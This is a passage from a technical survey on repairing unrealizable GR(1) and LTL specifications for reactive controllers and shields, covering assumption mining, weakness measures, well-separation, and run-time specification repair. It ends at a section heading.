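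| Holds in every play of the counterstrategy | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|
| FG p | GF ¬p |
| F p | G ¬p |
| F(p ∧ X q) | G(p → X ¬q) |

The algorithm treats the counterstrategy as a graph and initially ignores the values of the variables. For FG p, it collects all states that lie on a cycle, because every play eventually stays among them. For F p, it looks for small sets of states that every play must visit. It tests a set by deleting its states and checking whether an infinite path from the start remains. For F(p ∧ X q), it uses such a set as p and all possible successors of its states as q.

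The algorithm then replaces each state with the environment's inputs in that state, keeping only the variables that the designer selected. Alur and colleagues prove that the resulting patterns are the strongest of their form that hold in every play. The assumptions negate these patterns, so they are the weakest of their form for the selected variables. Selecting fewer variables gives shorter assumptions, but these can restrict the environment more. The selection does not affect the upper limit on the number of assumptions per counterstrategy.

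### A request-grant protocol, round by round

Alur and colleagues illustrate the loop with a protocol that they take from Li and colleagues. The inputs are request and clear, the outputs are grant and valid, and there are no assumptions at first. The guarantees are:

```
G(request → X F grant)
G((clear ∨ grant) → X ¬grant)
G(clear → ¬valid)
GF(grant ∧ valid)
```

The last guarantee demands a valid grant infinitely often. A clear signal turns off valid in the same step and grant in the next, so after the first step the system can issue a valid grant only if clear has been off for two steps in a row. One of the refinements that Alur and colleagues list takes three additions:

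| Round | How the environment can win | Pattern | Assumption added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request and clear are always on | FG request | GF ¬request |
| 2 | Clear is always on, and request goes off in every third step | F(clear ∧ ¬request) | G(clear → request) |
| 3 | Both inputs are on in one step and off in the next, alternating forever | F(¬request ∧ X clear) | G(¬request → X ¬clear) |
| 4 | It cannot win | – | – |

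The conflict arises because clear blocks the valid grants, but the first added assumption restricts only request. The algorithm cannot restrict clear here because request is the only variable selected for the pattern FG p. The environment responds by turning request off now and then while keeping clear on.

After the third addition, whenever request is off, clear is off in that step and the next. The first assumption ensures that this happens infinitely often, so the system can keep issuing valid grants. It is still necessary because without it the environment could return to its original counterstrategy.

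The algorithm also finds two shorter refinements:

```
G(¬request ∨ ¬clear)  ∧  G(request ∨ ¬clear)
G(request → X ¬clear)  ∧  G(¬request → X ¬clear)
```

The first refinement forbids the clear signal altogether, and the second forbids it from the second step on. Both make the specification realizable, but a protocol with a clear signal presumably needs to use it. A breadth-first search reaches these refinements before the more useful one because they contain only two assumptions.

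### The lift and the bus arbiter

Alur and colleagues also applied their method to the three-floor lift, which may move up only if some button is on but has to visit every floor infinitely often. The tool's counterstrategy leaves all buttons off forever. If "some" means that at least one button is on, the three patterns give these assumptions:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| G some | Contradicts the assumption that all buttons are off at the start |
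| GF some | Makes the specification realizable |
| G(¬some → X some) | Makes the specification realizable |

Alur and colleagues consider GF some more reasonable, since the other assumption requires a call after every step without one. GF some resolves all six of the lift's unrealizable cores, because in each of them the environment wins by eventually leaving all buttons off. With the template method, the designer would have to supply a template with three variables, and only one of its eight versions holds in the counterstrategy.

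For the second case study, Alur and colleagues took a realizable specification of the AMBA bus arbiter and deleted the assumption GF HREADY, which states that the bus is ready for a new transfer infinitely often. The method recovered this assumption from the first counterstrategy, which had five states and led to five candidates. Finding all refinements of up to two rounds required five counterstrategies, each with at most 25 states.

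This test was easier than a real repair because Alur and colleagues selected HREADY as the only variable for liveness assumptions. The method had to find the form of the missing assumption but not the variable it involved. The paper does not report running times in seconds, but generating assumptions took 0.6% of the total time for the lift and 28.6% for the bus. The rest went into steps such as solving games and checking for contradictions.

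### Interpolants instead of selected variables

Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, argue that designers often cannot know which variables cause the conflict. A poor selection gives assumptions that miss the cause and restrict the environment unnecessarily, as GF ¬request would have done if the search had gone on to forbid clear. Their method selects the variables automatically using Craig interpolants. If formulas A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and contains only variables that appear in both.

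In this method, A describes the assumptions and the environment's behaviour in the counterstrategy, and B describes the guarantees in an unrealizable core. Suppose the minepump has lost its no-overlap assumption and has the electricity tariff as an additional input. The environment wins by sending high water and methane in step 1, when power happens to be cheap:

```
A:            highwater₁ ∧ methane₁ ∧ cheap₁
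B:            (highwater₁ → pump₂) ∧ (methane₁ → ¬pump₂)
Interpolant:  highwater₁ ∧ methane₁
```

The tariff does not occur in B, so it cannot appear in the interpolant, and the designer did not have to say that it was irrelevant. Negating the interpolant and requiring the result at every step gives the missing assumption, G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane).

The method has to turn each interpolant back into GR(1) assumptions. Cavezza and Alrajeh prove that these assumptions exclude the counterstrategy if the interpolant is "fully separable", meaning that it splits into parts suitable for this translation. They also prove that the loop ends after finitely many rounds.

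In the case studies, refinements generated by interpolation removed at least one unrealizable core more often than those from earlier methods. Interpolation reportedly found more solutions than template-based methods in a fixed time, even though it generated fewer candidates per round. For some specifications, it found solutions where the other methods found none.

### Dropping assumptions that later ones replace

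The standard loop only adds assumptions, so it can keep one that a later addition has made unnecessary. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* gives an example using the request-grant protocol, with GF ¬request already assumed. Interpolation first proposes GF ¬clear, which is not sufficient, and then G(¬valid → X ¬clear). The loop returns both, although the second would be sufficient without the first. Whenever clear is on, the third guarantee keeps valid off, so the second assumption forces clear off in the next step. Clear therefore cannot stay on forever, which is all that GF ¬clear requires.

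The loop would never test the second assumption alone, because it doesn't go back to shorter refinements. The paper's algorithm removes redundant assumptions in every round. It records which of the counterstrategies found so far each assumption excludes, and drops an assumption if others already exclude all of the same ones. In the paper's example, a refinement contains a₁, a₂ and a₃, and a new assumption a′ excludes the latest counterstrategy c′:

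| Assumption | Counterstrategies it excludes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | c₁ | Drop |
| a₂ | c₂, c₃ | Keep, because only a₂ excludes c₂ |
| a₃ | c₃, c₄ | Drop |
| a′ | c₁, c₃, c₄, c′ | Keep, because only a′ excludes c′ |

The result is minimal only with respect to the counterstrategies found so far. A dropped assumption can become necessary again later, and the search can return to a refinement it has tried before. The algorithm therefore stores each refinement with the counterstrategies it excludes, and skips a refinement only if both match an earlier entry. Comparing refinements alone could stop the search from reaching a solution, because the same refinement with a new set of counterstrategies can lead to different next steps.

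A hybrid version adds both the minimized and the full refinement to the queue. This can help because the assumptions a generator produces depend on the current refinement. For an AMBA arbiter with four masters, the single assumption G(¬hready → X hready) is sufficient, but interpolation produces it only after the refinement has grown to three assumptions.

The experiments ran each search for 24 hours on six specifications, three for bus arbiters and three for Lego robots. The table gives the number of solutions, with their most common length in parentheses:

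| Specification | Standard loop | Minimal refinements | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBA, 2 masters | 84 (4) | 59 (2) | 229 (2) |
| AMBA, 4 masters | 48 (4) | 24 (3) | 93 (4) |
| AMBA, 8 masters | 10 (4) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| ColorSort robot | 28 (5) | 22 (1) | 59 (6) |
| GyroAspect robot | 896 (3) | 483 (2) | 680 (2) |
| Humanoid robot | 150 (3) | 36 (1) | 164 (2) |

Minimization found fewer but shorter solutions. For ColorSort, each of its 22 solutions was a single assumption, while each of the standard loop's 28 had at least three. Of those 28, 26 contained one of the 22, so their other assumptions were unnecessary. For the arbiter with eight masters, minimization alone found no solutions, but the hybrid found one that was contained in all ten of the standard loop's solutions.

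The counts overstate how much choice a designer has, because the experiments compared solutions only by their text. Two equivalent assumptions that are written differently therefore count as two solutions.

The searches were also slow. For the arbiter with two masters, the standard loop tested 279 refinements in 24 hours, about one every five minutes. With minimization, it tested 463, about one every three minutes, because games with fewer assumptions take less time to solve.

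For each specification, the experiments used either interpolation or multivarbias, whichever had found more solutions with the standard loop. This was interpolation for the arbiters and ColorSort, and multivarbias for the other two robots.

### Two symbolic algorithms

Alur and colleagues search the counterstrategy state by state because the available tools produced it as an explicit graph. They suggest that symbolic methods, which work on whole sets of states, could handle larger specifications. Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019) developed two such methods for GR(1).

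**JVTS-Repair** generates assumptions from the justice violations transition system, the compact form of a counterstrategy. It is sound and can suggest many repairs, but it is incomplete, so it may find no repair even when one exists.

**GLASS** works directly from the specification, without a counterstrategy. It computes initial, safety and justice assumptions that allow the system to meet its guarantees of the same three types. It is sound and complete, but it suggests only one repair. A designer who finds that repair unrealistic has to use another method, such as JVTS-Repair, which may offer alternatives.

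In *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, Filippidis and Murray construct assumptions for several agents whose goals are unrealizable separately but achievable together. Each agent's assumptions describe how the other agents behave, and a designer can then turn them into guarantees for those agents, much as each car's shield in the platoon relies on the shield of the car behind.

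### Searching without counterstrategies

*Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) presents AuRUS, a genetic algorithm for full LTL. It maintains a population of candidate specifications, randomly changes and combines them, and favours those that are realizable and similar to the original. It can change guarantees as well as assumptions.

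The first candidates add assumptions of three forms: an input is on infinitely often, all inputs are on at once infinitely often, or the inputs are never all on at once. Sometimes one of these is enough. In a small arbiter, for example, two processes request a resource, and the arbiter may grant access only while an input a is on. The specification is unrealizable because the environment can keep a off forever. Adding the starting assumption GF a, which says that a is on infinitely often, makes it realizable. The starting assumptions mention only inputs. If they included an assumption such as G y about an output y, the system could win by turning y off and violating the assumption.

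AuRUS found repairs in every run for all 26 specifications tested. On average, it found about 23 times as many repairs as making random changes to the original specification did.

Language models can also propose candidates. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou et al., 2025) uses one to repair high-level robot controllers. It describes the environment and the controller to the model in ordinary language, then checks each proposed repair with formal methods. If a repair fails, it gives the model feedback about possible unsafe behaviour. Because of this check, a mistake by the model does not lead to an unverified repair. However, the model's failure to find a repair does not prove that none exists, whereas a complete algorithm such as GLASS can settle the question for added GR(1) assumptions.

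### Comparing the numbers of repairs

Brizzio and colleagues compared AuRUS with three methods that only add assumptions, using 11 GR(1) specifications, eight of which students wrote for robots. One of the three methods, labelled "Alur", is Maoz and colleagues' reimplementation of the pattern method.

| Specification | GLASS | JVTS-Repair | Alur | AuRUS (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG1 | 1 | 46 | 99 | 380 |
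| RG2 | 1 | 12 | 24 | 459 |
| Lift | 1 | 145 | 2 | 303 |
| GyroV1 | 1 | 7 | 23 | 530 |
| GyroV2 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 618 |
| Humanoid458 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 582 |
| Humanoid503 | 1 | Timeout | Timeout | 3 |
| Humanoid531 | 1 | Timeout | Timeout | 86 |
| Humanoid741 | 1 | Timeout | Timeout | 80 |
| Humanoid742 | 1 | 3 | Timeout | 99 |
| PCarV2-888 | 1 | 289 | Timeout | 3 |

GLASS repaired all 11 specifications, JVTS-Repair repaired eight, and the pattern method repaired six. These results fit the claim by Maoz and colleagues that their symbolic algorithms scale better than earlier methods, although they also wrote the version of the pattern method used in this comparison.

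The comparison with AuRUS is uneven. The timeouts are for a ten-minute limit, whereas AuRUS could run for two hours. It took at least 15 minutes on each of these specifications and the full two hours on the last five. AuRUS also has far more possible repairs because it can change guarantees. Only one of GLASS's 11 repairs was equivalent to a repair from AuRUS, so the two methods mostly offer the designer different options.

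The 24-hour experiments add a further difficulty, since a method that finds nothing in ten minutes might find many solutions in a day. More repairs are also not necessarily better. For the lift, the pattern method found two repairs and JVTS-Repair found 145, all of which the designer would have to read before choosing one.

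## Judging an added assumption

An added assumption can make a specification realizable and still be useless. Alur and colleagues discard additions that contradict the existing assumptions, because any specification is realizable if no environment can satisfy its assumptions. This check misses assumptions that an environment can satisfy only with the system's help. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* gives the example `F out`, which requires the output `out` to be high eventually. Some traces satisfy it, but the system can violate it by keeping `out` low forever, and then has no guarantees to meet. An assumption should therefore be realizable for the environment, meaning that some environment can satisfy it whatever the system does.

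An assumption that passes this test can still exclude too much, add nothing, or be false.

### How much an assumption excludes

Designers usually prefer the weakest sufficient assumption, because the resulting controller works in the most environments. The standard comparison uses implication. For the lift, G(¬some → X some) requires every step without a call to be followed by a step with one. This implies GF some, so GF some is weaker. Implication does not order many pairs of assumptions, however. For example, "device 1 requests the bus infinitely often" neither implies nor follows from "devices 2 and 3 both request the bus infinitely often", although it seems to require less of the environment.

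Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, compare such assumptions by how many behaviours they allow. Their measure is the Hausdorff dimension, a concept from fractal geometry. For safety assumptions, it gives the rate at which the number of allowed finite traces grows with their length. If an assumption G B restricts each step separately, the dimension is:

```
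dim(G B) = log_r (number of valuations that satisfy B)
r        = 2^(number of variables)
```

A valuation gives a value to every variable. Three Boolean variables a, b and c have eight possible valuations, so r is 8. G(a ∧ b) allows two valuations per step, so its dimension is log₈ 2, or 1/3. G c allows four, so its dimension is log₈ 4, or 2/3. Neither formula implies the other, but G c is weaker by this measure because its dimension is higher.

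The same kind of count can compare two repairs of the request-grant protocol:

```
Short:  G ¬clear
Long:   GF ¬request ∧ G(clear → request) ∧ G(¬request → X ¬clear)
```

Neither implies the other. The long repair allows some clear signals, while the short one allows request to stay on forever. The table counts the input sequences that each allows:

| Steps | All sequences | Short repair | Long repair |
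|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 21 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 55 |

Each further step multiplies the count by 2 for the short repair and by about 2.62 for the long one. With two inputs, r is 4, so the dimensions are 0.5 and about 0.69. The long repair has the higher dimension, so it is weaker even though it contains more formulas.

This count ignores GF ¬request, because a justice assumption excludes no finite trace. Cavezza and colleagues therefore use a pair of numbers. The dimension of the whole assumption is d₁. The dimension of the behaviours that only the justice conditions exclude is d₂. A higher d₁ means a weaker assumption, and if two assumptions have the same d₁, the one with the lower d₂ is weaker. For additions to the lift's existing assumptions, they obtained these values, ordered from weakest to strongest:

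| Added assumption | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| GF some | 0.7925 | 0.5 |
| GF(button 2 ∨ button 3) | 0.7925 | 0.5975 |
| GF button 1 | 0.7925 | 0.695 |
| G(¬some → X some) | 0.7746 | 0 |

Implication cannot order the two assumptions in the middle rows. In tests on repairs for a bus arbiter with two masters, the measure distinguished 89% of pairs and implication distinguished 64%. With four masters, the figures were 79% and 69%. With eight masters, Cavezza and colleagues needed 15 hours to compute the measure for all 158 candidates. In the same time, implication checks covered only a small fraction of the 12,403 pairs.

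The measure can give two assumptions the same value even when one is strictly weaker. For example, G stop and G(stop → X stop) both have dimension 0, although only the latter lets the environment delay stopping. Cavezza and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with safety assumptions if the weaker one always lets the environment return to its initial range of behaviours. They consider this condition typical of specifications written by hand.

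Counting also weights every behaviour equally. In a version of the lift with an alarm that stops it, the assumption that the alarm never sounds has a slightly higher d₁ (0.3746) than the assumption that nobody calls from floor 1 (0.3694). Cavezza and colleagues find this sensible, since forbidding alarms excludes only traces in which the lift ends up stopped. But a designer who assumes the alarm never sounds has no guarantee about how the lift behaves when it does.

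### Assumptions that the system can break

Klein and Pnueli call an environment well-separated if the system cannot force it to violate its assumptions. Without this property, a controller can satisfy its specification without reaching its goals. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* describes a specification that assumed that the station sensor does not change while the forklift stands still, and that moving forward eventually takes the forklift off a station. The resulting controller sometimes moved forward for one step and, if still on the station, stopped forever. The sensor then could not change, so the assumption about leaving the station failed and the controller no longer had to reach its goals.

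A GR(1) shield can also let an agent enter states from which it may be unable to reach its goal, because the shield's winning region includes states where the system can win only by breaking an assumption.

A plausible repair can contain this fault. Consider the bus arbiter that may grant access only while an input a is on, meaning that the bus is unlocked. Georgescu and colleagues suggest two replacements for the assumption that the bus is never locked, and describe both as keeping all guarantees:

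```
GF a
G((grant1 ∨ grant2) → a)
```

GF a restricts only an input, and under it the arbiter can wait until the bus unlocks. The other formula is equivalent to one of the arbiter's guarantees, that it grants nothing while the bus is locked. If the environment locks the bus forever while master 1 keeps requesting it, an arbiter that never grants access satisfies the assumption but leaves master 1 waiting forever, which violates another guarantee. On the plain reading of the implication, the arbiter can then win only by granting access to the locked bus, which violates both the assumption and the equivalent guarantee.

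In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert developed a way to detect specifications that are not well-separated. Conner and colleagues added this check to the synthesis tool slugs. The tool removes the system's initial and safety guarantees and replaces its justice guarantees with "false", so the system can win only by making an assumption fail. If the new winning region contains a state that the environment can reach while keeping its assumptions, the specification is not well-separated.

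The tool can also repeat the check on subsets of the assumptions to find a small core that causes the problem. *Spectra* (2019) describes similar support, including generating a strategy that shows how the system forces the violation. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* notes, however, that a designer may accept a forced violation after an input that the assumptions allow but the real environment cannot produce.

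Maoz and Ringert evaluated their method on 79 specifications and concluded that the fault is common. Ma'ayan and Maoz list it among the inherent obstacles their students met. A designer should therefore run the check even on specifications that come from a tool. Conner and colleagues' software reports the fault without blocking synthesis.

### Controllers that leave the environment a chance

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, by Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, changes what counts as an acceptable controller, as an alternative to changing the assumptions. Their example is a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls block vertical movement in the outer columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. It shares the maze with an obstacle, which the designer assumes will visit the other two corners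 infinitely often.

The robot can achieve its goals by waiting for the obstacle to clear the middle. The standard algorithm found an easier strategy, which wins by making the assumption about the obstacle fail. If the obstacle moves to the upper row, the robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever, so the obstacle can never visit that corner again. If the obstacle does not start moving, the robot stays in the middle and blocks it there.

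Majumdar and colleagues require the controller to be non-conflicting, which means that after every finite play, the environment must still have some way to satisfy its liveness assumptions. No additional GR(1) guarantee can express this, because it depends on which continuations remain possible, not only on the trace that occurs. Their algorithm uses four nested fixpoints instead of three, but the number of symbolic steps is still at most quadratic in the number of states.

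In mazes where the robot could block the obstacle, the standard algorithm did so every time. The non-conflicting controllers were much larger:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Much of the difference arises because parking takes few states. When the researchers let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, blocking no longer worked. For the 3 × 20 maze, the standard controller then had 3,926 states and the non-conflicting controller had 6,000, but the non-conflicting controller still took over four times as long to compute.

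A non-conflicting controller leaves the environment some way to keep its assumptions, but the real environment may be unable to use it. In the maze, the robot's strategy sometimes leaves the obstacle only one corner to go to. If the obstacle must first return to the other corner to recharge, the robot still blocks it. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents a similar synthesis of "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, and faster ways to detect specifications that would let a controller do so.

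### Requirements that do no work

An assumption can be harmless but have no effect. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if a simpler version of it has the same meaning. For example, if the lift's designer adds both G(¬some → X some) and GF some, the second is redundant because the first implies it.

Vacuity can also reveal that an assumption has made a guarantee redundant. If the arbiter's designer assumes that the bus is never locked, the rule against granting access to a locked bus never applies, and deleting it would not change the specification's meaning. But the designer presumably wrote the rule because the bus can be locked, so it is better to question the assumption than to delete the rule. If the designer assumes GF a instead, the rule can apply again.

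Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, detect vacuous formulas and vacuous values in a variable's domain by reducing the problem to LTL satisfiability. They also compute vacuity cores to locate the cause. In benchmarks from the literature, they found that vacuities are common and removing vacuous formulas can make synthesis much faster.

An assumption can be unnecessary for realizability without being vacuous. The minepump's basic specification is realizable without the drainage assumption, but the assumption still excludes behaviour that no other formula excludes, such as a weak pump leaving the water high after two steps of pumping. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* describes a method that removes such assumptions until every remaining one is necessary. A controller synthesized from the reduced specification meets the same guarantees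 in more environments.

### Whether the assumption is true

A weak, well-separated and necessary assumption can still be false. When weakness means implication, the weaker assumption is at least true wherever the stronger one is. Weakness measured by dimension doesn't guarantee this, as GF(button 2 ∨ button 3) counts as weaker than GF button 1, but in a building where people only ever call the lift from floor 1, only GF button 1 is true.

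**Engineering review** can use knowledge that no recording contains. An engineer can check the drainage assumption by comparing the pump's capacity with the highest possible inflow. Alur and colleagues note that the designer can check a suggested assumption against the design intent, and *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* argues for concise assumptions because engineers have to assess them. But reviewers can overlook rare events, or accept a doubtful assumption because synthesis fails without it.

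**Run-time monitoring** tests the assumption against the real environment. A single step with both high water and methane refutes the no-overlap assumption, but no finite run can prove it. For a justice assumption, such as the recurring methane-free window, a monitor can only warn that the event is overdue, for example after 100 steps without it. Monitoring may detect a false assumption too late to prevent a violation, so the designer needs to plan the shield's response in advance.

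**Learning from recorded behaviour** can use evidence from before deployment. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, present GR1MINE, which learns assumptions and guarantees together from good and bad traces. Each trace is a finite sequence with a final part that repeats forever, so the tool can evaluate justice conditions on it. GR1MINE fixes the overall GR(1) form and uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, to fill in the conditions. It starts with single variables and a few conditions, then tries larger formulas, and returns the first one that separates the two sets of traces:

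```
Good trace:  if all assumptions hold, all guarantees hold
Bad trace:   all assumptions hold, and at least one guarantee fails
```

For each of 120 benchmark specifications, the researchers generated 20 good and 20 bad traces of six steps. Half the specifications were GR(1) specifications of hardware protocols, and the other half came from the reactive synthesis competition and were not in GR(1) form. They compared GR1MINE with ATLAS, a more general learner, with a limit of three minutes per specification:

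| Learner | GR(1) specifications solved | Other specifications solved | Unrealizable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1MINE | 60 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 0 of 98 |
| ATLAS, any LTL formula | 33 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 12 of 51 |
| ATLAS, one justice assumption and one justice guarantee | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 23 |

The unrealizable results show why the learner must account for which variables are inputs. For one data buffer, ATLAS returned a formula requiring a sender to eventually make a request. Synthesis treats this formula as a guarantee, but the controller cannot control the sender. GR1MINE can use such a condition only as an assumption.

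### What separating traces leaves open

"Solved" means that GR1MINE found a formula that separates the 40 traces. Kouteili and colleagues did not test the formulas on traces the learner had not seen, and many formulas can separate the same 40. If methane never occurs in a mine's records, "there is never methane" fits them as well as "there is never methane and high water together". An event absent from 20 independent recordings could still occur in up to about 14% of runs, at 95% confidence. The benchmark traces were also artificial, with half constructed by a solver to satisfy the assumptions and the rest produced by random sampling.

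The 98 realizable results are weaker evidence than they seem. GR1MINE's justice guarantees contain only outputs, so if a formula has no safety or initial conditions, the system can normally fulfil each guarantee in turn whatever the environment does. The realizability of such a formula is therefore little evidence that it describes the intended behaviour.

GR1MINE requires only the bad traces to satisfy the assumptions. A good trace passes if it violates an assumption, so GR1MINE can learn an assumption that is false in every recording of normal operation. A designer should therefore check a learned assumption against the good traces, including some that the learner did not use, before using it for a shield.

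## Weakening requirements and repairing a shield at run time

If high water and methane can occur together in a mine, no true assumption makes the original minepump specification realizable, so the designer has to weaken the requirements on the pump. At design time, several synthesis methods compute a system that satisfies as much of an unrealizable specification as possible. If the environment later violates an assumption, a repair procedure can change the specification and replace the shield while the agent is in use.

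### Satisfying as much as possible

In *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu divide the requirements into hard ones, which the system must satisfy in every case, and soft ones, which are safety requirements it may violate temporarily. The algorithm looks for a system that satisfies the soft requirements as well as possible. For the minepump, the designer could make the methane guarantee hard and the high-water guarantee soft.

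Best-effort synthesis (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, *Best-Effort Synthesis*, 2021) keeps every requirement but does not require a strategy to succeed in every environment. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in all the same environments and at least one more. For the two pump guarantees, such a strategy turns the pump on after high water alone and off after methane alone, because this succeeds in every mine where the two never coincide. Once they coincide, no strategy can satisfy the whole specification, so best-effort synthesis no longer restricts the pump, even when there is only methane.

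*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) gives each objective a value and maximizes the total value achieved. It uses LTLf, a version of LTL for tasks that end after finitely many steps. In its example, a robot can visit five rooms of equal value. One path always leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment controls a switch that sends the robot either towards Rooms 2 and 3 or towards Rooms 4 and 5.

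| Method | What it maximizes | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | The value of a set of objectives, fixed in advance, that the strategy is certain to satisfy | Goes to Room 1 |
| Max-observation | The value satisfied in the worst case, whichever objectives these turn out to be | Takes the path with the switch and visits two rooms |
| Incremental max-observation | The worst-case value from every point the task can reach | Takes the same path, but goes from Room 2 to Rooms 4 and 5 if that way is open, and so visits three rooms |

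If the objectives have the same values in both methods, max-observation never does worse than max-guarantee. Max-guarantee is still the better choice when an objective is useful only if people can rely on it in advance. Max-guarantee is closely related to repair with hitting sets, since the objectives it gives up form a hitting set of the unrealizable cores, chosen to have the lowest total value.

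These methods treat each objective as either satisfied or not satisfied over the whole task, which works poorly for the minepump. Suppose each guarantee must hold for 100 steps, and high water and methane can coincide at any time. No strategy can be certain of satisfying both guarantees, so a pump that never runs is optimal under max-guarantee and max-observation. While the environment can still force a violation later, satisfying both guarantees so far gains nothing in the worst case, so even the incremental version may ignore high water until almost the last step. If the designer instead weakens the high-water guarantee to apply only when there is no methane, both guarantees are realizable and the pump has to run whenever it safely can.

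These methods are also limited as a basis for shields because they assume finite tasks. In LTLf, a "never" rule has to hold only until the agent ends the task, but a shield usually has to enforce its rules for as long as the agent runs.

### Experiments with optimal synthesis

To find an optimal strategy, Cao and colleagues translate each objective into an automaton, combine the automata into one game, and look for the highest total value that the agent can secure. With n objectives, there can be 2ⁿ sets of objectives to check. Their improved incremental algorithm starts each search from the states already found to be winning at a higher value, so its running time is linear in the size of the combined automaton. That automaton can still be very large, and in the worst case max-guarantee and max-observation are as hard as ordinary LTLf synthesis.

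The researchers tested the methods on 1,145 unrealizable specifications from the reactive synthesis competition. Each specification joined 2 to 50 formulas with "and", and the researchers treated each formula as a separate objective. They ran the tests on a laptop with a time limit of 300 seconds.

| Method | Specifications solved |
|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | 1,060 (93%) |
| Max-observation | 1,005 (88%) |
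| Incremental max-observation, extending the basic algorithm | 1,006 (88%) |
| Incremental max-observation, improved algorithm | 1,008 (88%) |

In 30 cases, the tool ran out of time while still translating individual formulas. Max-guarantee was noticeably faster on some specifications because it can use a smaller game for a subset of the objectives. Max-observation always needs the full game, and its targets can be complicated. For example, there are 4,845 ways to satisfy 16 objectives out of 20, and the tool has to represent all of them.

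Max-observation secured a higher value than max-guarantee on only 16 specifications, so whether the agent committed to its objectives in advance rarely mattered on these benchmarks. The benchmarks were single specifications that the researchers split up, and the difference could be larger for specifications that designers write as lists of separate goals. The researchers report running times and memory use for the incremental version, but not how often it satisfied more objectives.

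### Repair after a broken assumption

A designer can use these methods only after realizing that an assumption might fail, and often the first sign is an observed violation. If violations are rare and brief, a controller may tolerate them without repair. Ehlers and Topcu (2014), in *Resilience to Intermittent Assumption Violations in Reactive Synthesis*, define a controller as resilient if it can cope with a finite number of glitches, each lasting at most k steps, with at least b normal steps between them. But if high water and methane keep coinciding, the specification has to change.

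Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for this in *Adapting Specifications for Reactive Controllers*, and Georgescu and colleagues built it into a shield for learning agents. It combines Spectra with ILASP, a system for inductive logic programming, which means learning logical rules from examples. The procedure has five steps:

1. A monitor compares each step of the run with the assumptions. If one fails, it pauses the agent and passes on the trace.
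2. ILASP weakens the failed assumptions so that the trace satisfies them.
3. Spectra checks whether the original guarantees are realizable under the weaker assumptions. If they are, the procedure goes straight to step 5.
4. Otherwise, Spectra computes a counterstrategy, and ILASP weakens the guarantees so that the behaviour in the counterstrategy no longer violates them. This step repeats with new counterstrategies until the specification is realizable.
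5. Spectra computes the new winning region, which becomes the new shield.

When high water and methane coincide in the minepump, ILASP drops the no-overlap assumption, which makes the guarantees unrealizable. ILASP then learns from a play of the counterstrategy, and the pump's setting in that play determines which guarantee it has to weaken:

| Pump after high water and methane | Guarantee the play violates | Possible weakening |
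|---|---|---|
| Off | High-water guarantee | G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump) |
| On | Methane guarantee | G((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → X ¬pump) |

Either change makes the specification realizable, but the one in the second row requires the pump to run whenever the water is high, even near methane. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel note that an algorithm cannot choose between such repairs on logical grounds, because the formulas do not include the danger of an explosion. They found that choosing a suitable counterstrategy and play can determine in advance which guarantee the learner weakens. In the shielding work, Georgescu and colleagues weaken the high-water guarantee because they consider pumping near methane more dangerous, so the result of the automatic repair depends on human judgement.

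### The soundness theorem

Georgescu and colleagues state a soundness theorem for the procedure. If the original specification is realizable and the observed trace violates its assumptions, the repaired specification has four properties:

- The observed trace satisfies the new assumptions.
- The new specification is realizable.
- Every behaviour that satisfies the old assumptions also satisfies the new ones.
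- Every behaviour that satisfies the old guarantees also satisfies the new ones.

A specification whose assumptions and guarantees are all "true" also has these properties, and its shield would permit everything. The procedure tries smaller changes first and would reach this specification only if they all failed, but the theorem doesn't limit how much protection a repair may remove. A weakened guarantee may be the one people needed, and the repaired shield is correct only in that it enforces the weakened specification.

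Georgescu and colleagues also conclude that the current state always lies in the new winning region, so the agent can continue without a deadlock, but this does not follow from the theorem. Realizability means that the system can win from the initial state, and the old shield may already have let the agent reach a state outside the new winning region.

The 100-litre water tank is a counterexample. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres, the highest level the shield allows, and the monitor then measures an inflow of 3 litres per second, above the assumed maximum of 2. The repair can raise that maximum to 3 and keep every guarantee, since a shield that forbids opening above 90 litres would satisfy the new specification. But the valve is already open, and the tank can overflow before the valve is allowed to close, even though all four properties hold. A repair procedure must therefore also check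 whether the current state is in the new winning region and have a fallback if it isn't.

### The minepump experiment

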